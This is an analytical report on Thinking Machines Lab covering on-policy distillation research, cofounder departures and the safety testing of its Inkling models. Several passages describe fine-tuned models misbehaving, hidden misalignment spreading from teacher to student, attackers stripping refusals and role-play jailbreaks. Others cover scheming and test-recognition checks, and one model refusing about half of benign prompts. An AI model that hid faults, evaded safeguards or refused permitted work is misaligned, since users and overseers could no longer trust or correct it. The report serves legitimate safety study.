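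Large developers now use the method to combine specialist models. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model. The DeepSeek-V4 report cites Lu's post alongside MiniLLM. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities across the whole vocabulary instead of grading only the chosen token. Thinking Machines also used the method to train a preview version of Inkling-Small, with the larger Inkling as the teacher.

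### When the method fails

Lu called reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low divergence always means the teacher assigns high probability to what the student writes. Fu and colleagues later showed that a student can match its teacher and still write nonsense. Their student got stuck repeating text. Once the repetition had begun, the teacher also assigned high probability to more of it, so the repeated tokens got good grades.

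Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) identified one cause of this failure in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*. If the teacher gives a low probability to the token a student uses to end its answers, training makes that token less likely. But the student almost never produces the teacher's preferred ending token, so it doesn't learn to use it, and its answers run on until they repeat. They switched to forward KL wherever the student gave too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. This raised average mathematics scores by 1.38 to 2.50 percentage points over grading only the chosen token.

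Some failures have a simpler technical cause. Two models may split the same marker into different tokens, so the teacher penalises a student for writing the right thing. In tests by Fu and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model, Lu's version of the method raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 28.2 to 36.4. Ignoring the mismatched markers raised it to 40.7, and comparing several of the teacher's likely tokens at each step gave 41.7. The teacher scored 56.0.

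A stronger teacher does not always help. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that distillation works only when the student and teacher reason in similar ways and the teacher has learned something the student has not. When they took a model that had improved through RL and distilled it from its own earlier version, it lost all the gains from RL. Distilling it from a larger model in the same family lowered its performance to the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student.

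The loss partly determines what a student can learn. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) represented facts as random tables of digits, which a model could only memorise, and skills as ways of combining several table lookups. After on-policy distillation with reverse KL, students solved 79% of problems with a new structure, while a control group solved under 1%. But the students answered only 13% of single questions about new facts. Using forward KL restored much of this transfer of facts. These results are consistent with Lu's work, in which the assistant learned the documents through supervised training and distillation served only to recover its behaviour.

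Results are less consistent for problems that the student cannot yet solve. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on competition problems the students were failing. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even as the students' divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. The same procedure added 4.6 points when the training did not concentrate on failures. Tang and Yang's students did learn a skill they had almost entirely lacked, perhaps because each teacher had started as a copy of the student and so wrote the same way.

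### Can it restore safe behaviour?

Lu's post gives other developers a recipe to follow, as the lab promised in its second safety pledge. But that pledge concerns safe systems, and IF-eval tests whether a model follows instructions, including harmless ones about format and length. A model could recover that ability and still comply with dangerous requests. Support for using the method to restore safety comes from later work by others.

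Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned models to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, which made the models misbehave more widely. They then distilled an aligned teacher into these models, using the models' own answers to ordinary prompts. Misbehaviour fell close to the original model's level, even though this training did not focus on safety.

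In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) repaired models that an attacker had fine-tuned on a useful task mixed with harmful examples. The original model was the teacher for harmful prompts, and the fine-tuned model was the teacher for the useful task. Llama-2-7B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 62.1% to 2.4%, and the model kept its new skill at writing database queries. Despite the title, the procedure trains on stored examples with forward KL, so the results support using an earlier model as the teacher more than they support Lu's particular method.

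The repaired Llama model still complied with 19.7% of harmful requests when the researchers changed the prompt format. The original model, which was the teacher, had complied with 18.6% in that format, so the repair apparently restored the teacher's weakness along with its refusals. The repair also worked less well if the defender guessed the attacker's prompt format wrongly. Even with the largest training set, the model then complied with 26% of harmful requests in the attacker's format.

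Two other studies suggest that training on the student's own answers can help with safety. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a small model trained on its own answers learned from a teacher whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. The small model's refusals survived later fine-tuning on mathematics better than those of a student that had imitated the teacher's text. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) used a copy of the model with added safety guidance as the teacher. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than off-policy distillation. The largest advantage was 8.85 points, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

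Developers would still need to choose the teacher carefully. The result from Li and colleagues implies that using an earlier model as the teacher can erase good training as well as bad. If a developer improved a model's refusals after saving the version used as the teacher, distillation might undo the improvement. These studies did not test that case, but a developer could check for it by running the same safety tests before and after distillation.

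### Passing on faults and copying strong models

A teacher can also pass on faults that do not appear in the training text. In another experiment, Askin and colleagues used the misaligned models to teach aligned students. On their tests, the original Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers 83.3%. After on-policy distillation on ordinary prompts, the students' rate was 67.2%, although they had trained only on their own writing. Supervised training on the teachers' text, with the harmful answers filtered out, produced a rate of 57.6%.

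Filtering out 15% to 20% of the students' answers during on-policy distillation left the students as misaligned as they were without the filter. Changing the prompts to mathematics problems made a larger difference, with a misalignment rate of only 24.5%. A developer therefore can't establish that distillation is safe by reading the training data, and has to test the teacher and the finished student.

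These students and teachers started from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which studied how hidden traits transfer through seemingly meaningless text, found that transfer works mainly when the two models share this starting point, and only with low-rank training such as LoRA. The danger may therefore be smaller when the teacher comes from another family. But Lu's method for restoring behaviour uses an earlier version of the student as the teacher, and Tinker trains only with LoRA, so these conditions would favour the spread of a hidden fault in the teacher.

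The method also makes a strong model's abilities cheaper to copy. Lu's 50- to 100-fold saving suggests that after one developer spends heavily on RL, others could reproduce much of the result for a small fraction of the cost. They would need the teacher's probabilities for text their own student had written. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, but a company with a closed model can withhold them. A copier would then have to imitate the model's text, which is less efficient. Tang and Yang's results suggest that reverse KL would copy reasoning skills more readily than specialist facts, but someone who wanted the facts could switch to forward KL. None of these studies measured whether a student trained this way also acquired dangerous abilities.

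## Cofounders leave, and what their leaving shows (from October 2025)

Four of the six cofounders of Thinking Machines left between October 2025 and July 2026. Only Mira Murati, the chief executive, and John Schulman, the chief scientist, remained, as Ramesh (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*. Weng, the most recent to go, had built OpenAI's safety team before she helped found the lab, but her exit doesn't show that the lab's commitment to safety left with her. None of the four is known to have given safety as a reason for leaving, and other explanations fit the exits at least as well as safety concerns do. The lack of outside enforcement is a more serious worry, because it makes the lab's safety pledges depend on whoever is in charge.

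### Who left and where they went

| Person | Role at the lab | Left | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Cofounder | October 2025 | Meta |
| Barret Zoph | Cofounder and chief technology officer | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Luke Metz | Cofounder | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Sam Schoenholz | Member of the founding team | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Lia Guy | Researcher | January 2026 | OpenAI |
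| Ian O'Connell | Researcher | January 2026 | Not reported |
| Lilian Weng | Cofounder | July 2026 | OpenAI |

Tulloch was returning to Meta, where he had worked for 11 years before joining OpenAI in 2023. Meta had tried to hire him earlier in 2025 with a package worth up to $1.5 billion, assuming top bonuses and a strong share price. He refused, then joined a few months later for an undisclosed sum, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

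The largest group left in one week. On 14 January 2026 Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were returning to the company. Zoph would report to her, and the other two to Zoph. News of Guy's and O'Connell's exits came the next day. Meta hired more of the lab's staff in the spring.

By late July, 13 of the lab's 42 founding staff had left, according to 虎嗅网's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026). That group of 42 is larger than the 29 employees the lab named at launch. If it includes the cofounders, the lab had lost two thirds of its cofounders and a quarter of its other founding staff (nine of 36).

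Three of the four departed cofounders soon left their next employers too. In August 2026, Zoph left OpenAI for Google and Metz left it for Meta's Superintelligence Labs (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Both had been at OpenAI for about seven months. On 9 September, Tulloch told colleagues at Meta that he was leaving after about eleven months there, without saying where he would go. He had reportedly waited until Meta launched its Muse models (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). Since all three left their next jobs so quickly, they may not have had a complaint specific to Thinking Machines.

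### The conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit

Murati announced on the night of 14 January that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph. In *Thinking Machines’ Personnel Shake-Up; ServiceNow Is Still Hiring Young Engineers*, Drew called the details murky and treated little beyond the public announcements as certain.

Kahn and Goldman set out two explanations for Zoph's departure. The technology publication Core Memory reported that Murati had told staff the lab had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". In a memo to OpenAI's staff, which Bloomberg reported, Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. Simo mentioned the allegation and wrote that OpenAI did not share the concerns. She also said publicly that the hiring had been in progress for several weeks. Zoph and the two companies either declined to comment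 on the record to Kahn and Goldman or did not reply.

The two companies agree that Murati ended Zoph's employment but disagree about why, and the public evidence doesn't show which is right. Each had a reason to prefer its own version, since OpenAI was defending a senior hire and Thinking Machines was seeking new investment just as it lost its chief technology officer. Neither mentions a dispute over testing, misuse or the release of a model, so the episode provides almost no evidence about the lab's approach to AI safety.

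### Weng's departure

Weng told colleagues on 27 July 2026 that she was leaving, 12 days after the lab released Inkling. Her last day was 28 July. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and that she wrote that "consistent stress and workload" had become more than her health could bear.

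爱范儿's *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026) gives more of the letter. Weng had taken sick leave while the rest of the company hurried to finish Inkling, and felt guilty about being away. She considered a smaller role with less pressure but decided it would not suit her, because she felt she was failing at any job she could not give all her energy to. Murati replied publicly that she was glad Weng was putting her health first.

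Within about a day of Weng's last day, OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to lead a team that supports its internal research. The team's work includes recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to improve training methods, research and the next generation of models. Her quick return to a leading AI company is compatible with her explanation, because she had written that she did not want her next job to be as a cofounder, and a research post has narrower duties. 虎嗅网 noted that her interests at Thinking Machines had already shifted towards reasoning and self-improvement.

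Weng's account of her health is specific and sufficient to explain why she left. The timing might also suggest a disagreement over Inkling's release, but there is no public evidence of one. In her farewell letter she called the model a remarkable milestone in the company's history, though people tend to be polite in such letters, so her praise can't rule out a private disagreement.

### Who remained, who joined and who works on safety

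After Weng left, Murati still ran the company and Schulman was still chief scientist. When Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, and that a lack of support for that work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. His main published contribution at Thinking Machines, the LoRA post, is about training efficiency.

Soumith Chintala, who already worked at Thinking Machines, replaced Zoph as chief technology officer in January 2026. He helped create PyTorch, the open-source software that many AI developers use to build and train models. Storyboard18's *Mira Murati’s thinking machines loses co-founders as senior leaders return to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Murati cited his more than ten years of contributions to the field when she announced the appointment. His background is in software infrastructure, so his promotion gave the company a new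 technical leader but did not add a safety specialist to the leadership.

The team from Workshop Labs, a startup building AI models personalised to individual users, also joined in 2026. Its founders, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, had written *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays arguing that AI could leave governments and companies with little reason to invest in ordinary people. Their concern about who holds power once AI can do most work fits the lab's stated mission of extending "human will and judgment", but it's a different problem from stopping someone using a model to build a weapon.

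The lab does not appear to have publicly named a head of safety, but in August 2026 it advertised for safety researchers at $350,000 to $475,000 a year. They would filter pretraining data, train models to handle harmful requests, build safety evaluations and red-team models before deployment. The advert focused particularly on "dual-use" requests, which can serve both harmful and legitimate purposes, and on how training determines where a model refuses. Such requests raise the conflict between preventing misuse and preserving users' freedom, which the lab left unresolved in its first safety pledge.

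A second Thinking Machines Lab advert was for a *Safety Operations Lead*, a job paying $190,000 to $300,000 to handle abuse of the lab's products. The lead would review flagged content and suspicious accounts every day, ban users where necessary, and build tools to detect abuse faster. Applicants needed at least seven years of experience in such work, including direct experience in at least one listed area, such as cybersecurity abuse or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

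The adverts show more clearly than Tinker's terms how the lab intends to monitor its customers. But they don't show how many people already did that work. An open post could mean that a team was growing, someone had left or nobody had held the job before. The operations advert was still open after Inkling's release and about eight months after Tinker had opened to everyone. If the post was new, the lab had been running both without a dedicated lead for abuse cases, though other staff might have shared the work.

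### Do the departures show that the lab neglected safety?

The argument that the cofounders' departures show a safety problem usually has two steps: people who know a company well leave when something is wrong, and at an AI company the problem may be that its leaders take too little care over dangerous systems. The first step has some force, since cofounders see internal decisions that outsiders cannot. The second needs evidence about why these people left, and most of the available evidence suggests other reasons.

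Money is the best-supported explanation for the January exits, although the evidence is weak. One unnamed former OpenAI researcher, who was in contact with the lab's staff but was not among those who left, told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". This account fits the wider market. A young company can offer shares that may one day be worth billions, but its larger rivals can pay more cash now. Google and Meta could also give researchers shares that they could sell within months.

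Access to GPUs may have mattered too. Researchers need many of them to test their ideas, and Nvidia gives priority to the established companies that buy the most. Thinking Machines did not announce its agreement for a gigawatt of Nvidia hardware until March 2026, two months after the January group left.

The same former researcher said some staff were also unhappy about the lack of a clear product plan, though the lab had recently dealt with the problem. Kahn and Goldman saw a possible sign of this at OpenAI, where Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz joined Simo's side of the company, which makes products, rather than Mark Chen's research division. They may have wanted to build products sooner than Thinking Machines could. The former researcher offered another possibility, that Simo had hired them partly to damage a competitor's fundraising.

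None of these explanations is specific to Thinking Machines. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) argues that many AI founders are researchers at heart and feel less attached to a company than earlier entrepreneurs did. Rival labs build such similar systems that moving between labs can seem like a small change. Many founders can also sell some of their shares early, which gives them less reason to stay until the company succeeds. Some researchers expect AI to automate much of their work and want to earn what they can before it does, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

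Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence to build safe superintelligent AI and nothing else, yet Meta hired away its cofounder and chief executive, Daniel Gross, in 2025. If a company with that purpose can lose a cofounder to a rival's offer, a similar loss at Thinking Machines is weak evidence about that lab's attitude to safety.

The cofounders' departures are only weak evidence that the lab is careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless lab had a 60% chance of losing most of its founders in this market and a careful one had a 50% chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Someone who first thought the lab equally likely to be careless or careful should then put the chance that it is careless at about 55%. The reasons people leave matter much more than how many leave. If a senior employee had instead resigned over a specific safety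 test that the lab had skipped, and such a resignation were ten times as likely at a careless lab, the same person should move from 50% to about 91%.

The departing cofounders' roles and destinations also make it less likely that they left over safety. Zoph had led technical work, and Metz and Tulloch had backgrounds in training infrastructure and evaluation. None of the three is known to have run safety work at the lab. They went to OpenAI and Meta, which were competing to build the most capable models, and neither would be an obvious choice for someone who thought Thinking Machines was being reckless.

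Weng's departure is harder to interpret because she had led safety work at OpenAI. Her teams there built datasets for testing harmful content, classifiers to detect it and methods for reducing a model's unsafe outputs. After the release of GPT-4, she assembled a safety group that grew to more than 80 people. She had the experience to judge whether Inkling's testing was adequate and to insist on more if it wasn't. But it is unclear whether she was responsible for safety at Thinking Machines, and her new job is mainly to speed up AI research. Losing her plausibly weakened the lab's safety expertise, even though she did not leave because of safety.

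### When people do cite safety

Researchers at other companies have been much more direct. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. 杨 reported that a researcher left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 because they feared the company and its competitors were racing to build technology that people might eventually be unable to control.

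Leike criticized his own employer's priorities, and other insiders could confirm or dispute what he said. The Anthropic researcher objected to the whole race, so that objection would also apply to Thinking Machines to the extent that it is taking part. Neither criticism resembles the public explanations for the exits from Thinking Machines.

But the lack of such protests shouldn't count in the lab's favor. By that measure, Thinking Machines would look safer than Anthropic, which has many more safety staff who might resign in protest. People who leave may also stay quiet because they are bound by their contracts, still own shares or don't want to worry a future employer. And when people left in January, the lab had not released a model of its own that they could object to.

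### Pledges that depend on people

The departure of four cofounders still matters for the lab's three safety pledges. Nobody outside the company enforces them, so much depends on informal pressure inside it. A cofounder can argue for a delay, ask to see test results or threaten to resign, and the chief executive has to take this more seriously than an objection from a new employee.

Their departure also leaves the lab more dependent on Murati. She could reportedly already outvote the other directors, and fewer colleagues of equal standing now remain to talk her out of a risky release. Chintala and Schulman may well dissuade her, but outsiders cannot know.

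Murati made a similar criticism of the industry in June 2026, in her first major public appearance in 18 months. She argued that AI has too few structural checks, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026). Such checks are useful because they keep working when the people change. For Thinking Machines, they could include written limits on what it will release, a named person with the authority to stop a release, and an outside body that can see the test results.

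Turnover can also harm safety work without anyone becoming less committed to it. Axios points out that research depends on trust and on knowledge that teams build over years, and frequent departures interrupt both. A red-teamer who leaves after months of learning how a model fails takes some of that knowledge along, unless the lab has written it down. Weng's letter also shows that at least one senior person was working beyond her limits before Inkling's release. Tired staff working to a deadline can miss things, which is a reason to look closely at the tests but not evidence that anyone missed something.

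Safety work continued after the January exits. Thinking Machines Lab's announcement *Inkling* (2026) includes a safety section, and the lab published a model card alongside it. Three of the cofounders had already left by then, so the quality of the lab's safety testing is better evidence about its commitment than the departures are.

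## Inkling: the first model release and its safety tests (July 2026)

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. They were the first models it had trained from scratch and the first covered by its pledge to prevent misuse. The lab commissioned four outside organisations to test Inkling, and concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of open-weight models already available. It published scores for how well the models resist harmful requests, but none for the harmful tasks they can do once someone has removed their refusals, although those scores matter more for an open-weight model.

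### Two models that anyone can download

Both are mixture-of-experts models. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion for each token, while Inkling-Small has 276 billion and uses 12 billion. They accept text, images and audio and reply in text. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model for any purpose. Inkling's download page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also links to the lab's acceptable-use policy, which forbids some purposes. It is unclear how far that policy binds someone who relies on the licence alone.

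The lab wrote that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and recommended it as a base for customisation. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who analyses new model designs, warned that small gaps in the lab's comparisons are hard to interpret, because some scores come from outside reports and others from the lab's own software. The gaps on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working in a computer's command line, are harder to dismiss. Inkling scored 63.8%, about 19 points below GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that scored 82.7%. OpenAI's closed GPT 5.6 Sol scored 89.5%.

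Inkling-Small is cheaper to run than Inkling and about as capable. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that it scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, against 77.6% for Inkling. It did worse on a test of short factual questions, scoring 20.6% against Inkling's 43.9%. In compressed form it runs on two of Nvidia's H200 processors, while Inkling needs eight. Many more people can therefore run it, including people who would use it for harm.

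### How the lab trained them

Thinking Machines Lab pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then fine-tuned the model on example answers written by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. This fine-tuning used a small share of the computing power spent after pretraining. Most of the rest went into RL, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks, the lab reported. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* drew attention to the lab's use of a Chinese model's output in a model it described as built from scratch.

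Inkling could have picked up Kimi K2.5's weak refusals from those example answers. On FORTRESS, a test of resistance to harmful requests, Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1% and Inkling 78.0%, so Inkling did not simply copy that weakness. The two models also have different starting points, which makes the transfer of hidden traits less likely. Inkling could still have inherited some other habit that FORTRESS doesn't measure.

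The lab explained in some detail how it trained Inkling to express the right amount of confidence. It used RL on real-world questions whose outcomes were already known, with a "proper scoring rule", under which the model scores best on average by stating its true estimate of the probability. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecast by the square of its error. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the penalty for forecasting 70% is 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, or 0.21 on average. The average penalty for forecasting 90% is 0.25, so exaggerating worsens the model's score.

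For longer answers, the lab combined two automated graders. One checked each answer against a list of points it should contain, but a model can exploit this check by including every plausible fact it can generate. The other searched the web to verify each claim and penalised those that failed. Another developer could build on this description, even though it omits the settings.

The lab published much less about how it taught Inkling to refuse harmful requests, although its second safety pledge was to share recipes for building safe systems. It wrote that it had trained the model to an internal spec. Thinking Machines' *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a form that EU law requires, adds that the lab works with vendors and experts on specialist datasets, including for safety. The model card's only statement about filtering is that data processing "may include"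 removing material to advance safety. This does not show whether the lab removed dangerous biology or malicious code before training.

RL also made Inkling's written reasoning shorter. It dropped articles and connecting words, so that "We need to understand" became "We need determine". The lab had not rewarded this directly and attributed it to pressure for efficiency. It called the shortened reasoning comprehensible and gave one example, from a mathematics problem. Anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning would need to check that the shortened version still reveals what influenced an answer.

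### What the lab and its outside testers examined

The lab ran internal evaluations in three tracks. The first covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks, and tested both what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered broader misuse, including harmful requests to a model that can use software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages. It used text, images and audio, since a model that refuses a written request might comply with the same request in speech. The lab reported that its models performed in line with other open-weight models in every track.

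Four outside organisations received early access to Inkling, each with its own remit:

- Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI companies, looked for answers that broke the lab's model spec.
- Handshake AI, which recruits specialists to train and test models, examined conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, tried to draw out dangerous CBRN and cyber abilities.
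- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested for scheming, sabotage and the ability to recognise a test.

The lab chose its testers sensibly, and two of them specialise in the dangers that most worry safety researchers. But the public knows their findings only through the lab's summary. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models "or, where relevant," no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. It does not say which tester reached which conclusion. The lab published this account on 31 July, 16 days after releasing Inkling's weights. At launch it had mentioned outside testers without naming them.

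The lab also tested whether the models flatter users, manipulate them, encourage emotional dependence or confirm delusions in everyday use. Some of these tests used long conversations, because such problems may not appear in a single reply.

The tests found that both models sometimes comply with a harmful request when the user disguises it as role-play or asks indirectly. The lab called this typical of open-weight models and advised companies to add a filter such as Meta's Llama Guard. A filter can protect the customers of a company that installs one, but someone who downloads the weights to misuse them will leave it out.

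### Testing without refusals

The lab fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them through its CBRN and cyber evaluations. It did this because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfill it, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The lab found that these versions provided no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

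This test is the most relevant to the decision to release the weights. If it was thorough, it addresses much of the concern about removable safeguards. However, the lab described training the models to comply and did not mention training them to get better at dangerous tasks. A capable attacker might do both, in which case the lab's versions would understate the worst case. The lab also did not publish how much computing power it used, what tools it gave the models or how many attempts they had at each task.

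The lab held back Inkling-Small's weights for two weeks, explaining at launch that it was still testing the model. It also used the time to improve the model. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes two more weeks of RL on coding tasks after the preview version. The delay could be an early example of putting caution before speed, but the lab might have waited for the extra training anyway.

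### What the published scores measure

The lab published results from two refusal benchmarks, FORTRESS (2025) and StrongREJECT. FORTRESS tests models on risks to national security and public safety. Its adversarial prompts seek harmful help, and its benign prompts resemble them but have legitimate purposes. StrongREJECT consists of plainly harmful requests. Higher scores are better in every column below.

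| Model | Weights | FORTRESS adversarial | FORTRESS benign | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | Open | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 86.3% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
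| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 65.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

The adversarial score is based on how many harm criteria each answer meets. Scale AI, which created FORTRESS and also tested Inkling, has three language models judge each answer against yes-or-no questions written for that prompt. If most of the judges answer yes to two questions out of five, the answer has a harm score of 40%. The average over all prompts is the model's risk score, where lower is better. Higher is better for Thinking Machines' percentages, which are probably 100% minus the risk score. If so, Inkling's answers met an average of 22% of the harm criteria, which doesn't mean that it complied with 22% of the requests.

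Benign prompts show when a model scores well on adversarial prompts by refusing too much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had by far the best adversarial score but refused almost half of the benign prompts. On Scale AI's set of 500, that would be about 225 refusals, compared with about 20 for Inkling. Inkling's scores are a reasonable compromise between preventing misuse and preserving users' freedom, the two parts of the lab's first safety pledge. GPT 5.6 Sol scored better on both tests, so the compromise did not have to sacrifice as much of either.

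Thinking Machines wrote that Inkling had the strongest built-in safeguards of any open-weight model it had compared on FORTRESS. Inkling did outscore the five rivals in the launch comparison, although Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was only 0.4 points behind. Two weeks later, the comparison in Inkling-Small's model card included MiniMax M2.7, which beat Inkling by more than eight points but refused more harmless requests. Inkling-Small scored lower than Inkling on the adversarial prompts.

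All 11 models scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worst on FORTRESS. Almost any recent model refuses a blunt request, so the test can catch a serious failure but can't distinguish good safeguards from mediocre ones.

### The marginal-risk standard

Thinking Machines based its release decisions mainly on marginal risk, comparing its models with open-weight models already available. An attacker will probably use the best model they can get. If GLM 5.2 is at least as useful for an attack and is already online, withholding Inkling would deprive everyone else of the model without hindering the attacker.

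Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best existing open-weight model gives an attacker a 2% chance of success. A new model that gives 1.5% adds no risk, because the attacker would use the old one, while a new model that gives 2.5% adds half a percentage point. The standard is a test of whether that half point is acceptable, not whether the original 2% was.

Several open-weight models beat Inkling on general tests of reasoning and coding, which is consistent with the lab's conclusion but doesn't prove it. The lab hypothesises that some dangerous abilities depend on specialist documents in the training data and do not emerge automatically from general intelligence. If so, a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger in one dangerous field. Only the CBRN and cyber scores could show whether this is true of Inkling, and the lab did not publish them.

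A more basic objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each increase the risk by 5% might all pass as small changes, yet together they would raise it by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A rule that allowed no increase would prevent this, but the lab's rule excludes only "material" added risk, and the lab did not define the term.

Even a rule against any increase in risk would let the least cautious developer set the limit for everyone. Once one company publishes a far more dangerous model, all the others can match it and truthfully report no increase. A defender of the standard could reply that restraint by the others would achieve little, because the dangerous model is already out. This reply is strong if the models are interchangeable, but weaker if a later model is cheaper to run, easier to adapt or able to work with images and speech, since people who could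 not have used the earlier model might be able to use that one.

The lab accepted part of this criticism. It wrote that showing a model does not advance the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient", and that it had also considered whether Inkling's multimodality, accessibility or capacity for customisation made harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that they did not, because people could already download models that were at least as strong in the dangerous fields. That answer again relies on the baseline, and does not directly address Inkling's unusual strength in audio among open-weight models or Inkling-Small's modest hardware needs. The lab added that it would have to change its approach as its models came closer to the frontier.

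The baseline can move quickly. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a successor on 5 November. The lab hosted the model first and planned to release the weights after outside safety testing. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the new model 31 on its index of general ability, 18 points more than Inkling-Small. The score on a test of automating office tasks rose from 5% to 46%. Artificial Analysis expected Inkling 2 Small to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China, which implies that at least one Chinese model still ranked above it. If dangerous abilities rose at a similar pace, the same standard would permit a much more dangerous release in November than in July.

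### What the lab left out

Thinking Machines published no CBRN or cyber scores, either with the model's refusals intact or with them removed, in either model card or in its account of the testing. It did not publish the outside testers' reports or name the open-weight models it used as the baseline for its dangerous-capability tests. It also did not say what result would have stopped the release, so outsiders can't know whether the lab set its limit before or after seeing how Inkling performed.

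Keeping some of this private is reasonable, since a detailed report on a biological weapons test could help an attacker. But an overall score, such as the share of tasks a model completed, would reveal little that is dangerous and would let outsiders check the claim that the release decision rests on.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, commented the day after launch that the model card was "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs". He liked the open licence and welcomed a new American competitor to the Chinese open-weight models. But he found "almost nothing of interest" in the lab's separate *Training Data Documentation* page. The page describes general practices and does not discuss Inkling specifically. For example, it lists the open internet, public repositories and third parties as sources of training data.

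The EU form is more informative, but still vague. The lab ticked the boxes for more than 10 trillion text tokens, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It named one large public dataset, Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. It said it had not trained Inkling on data from users of its services, which fits its promise to Tinker's customers. In answer to a question about which models generated synthetic data, the lab mentioned "third party models" without naming any, although it had named Kimi K2.5 in its launch post the same day.

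The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, graded the form C+ for both transparency (67%) and usefulness (71%). It deducted points mainly because Thinking Machines gave general answers where detail is encouraged. The part on data collected by web crawlers scored lowest, at 40% for usefulness.

### The unpublished model spec

The lab's third safety pledge included sharing model specs with outside alignment researchers. By July 2026, the lab had trained Inkling to follow a spec, and Scale AI had tested the model against one. The lab does not appear to have published its spec.

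The acceptable-use policy released with Inkling can't replace the spec, because it restricts what people may do with the model but doesn't cover how the model should answer, say, a nurse who asks about a lethal dose. Without the spec, a researcher who gets a worrying answer from Inkling can't tell whether the training failed or the lab intended that answer. Researchers also can't judge whether Scale AI was testing against strict or lenient rules.

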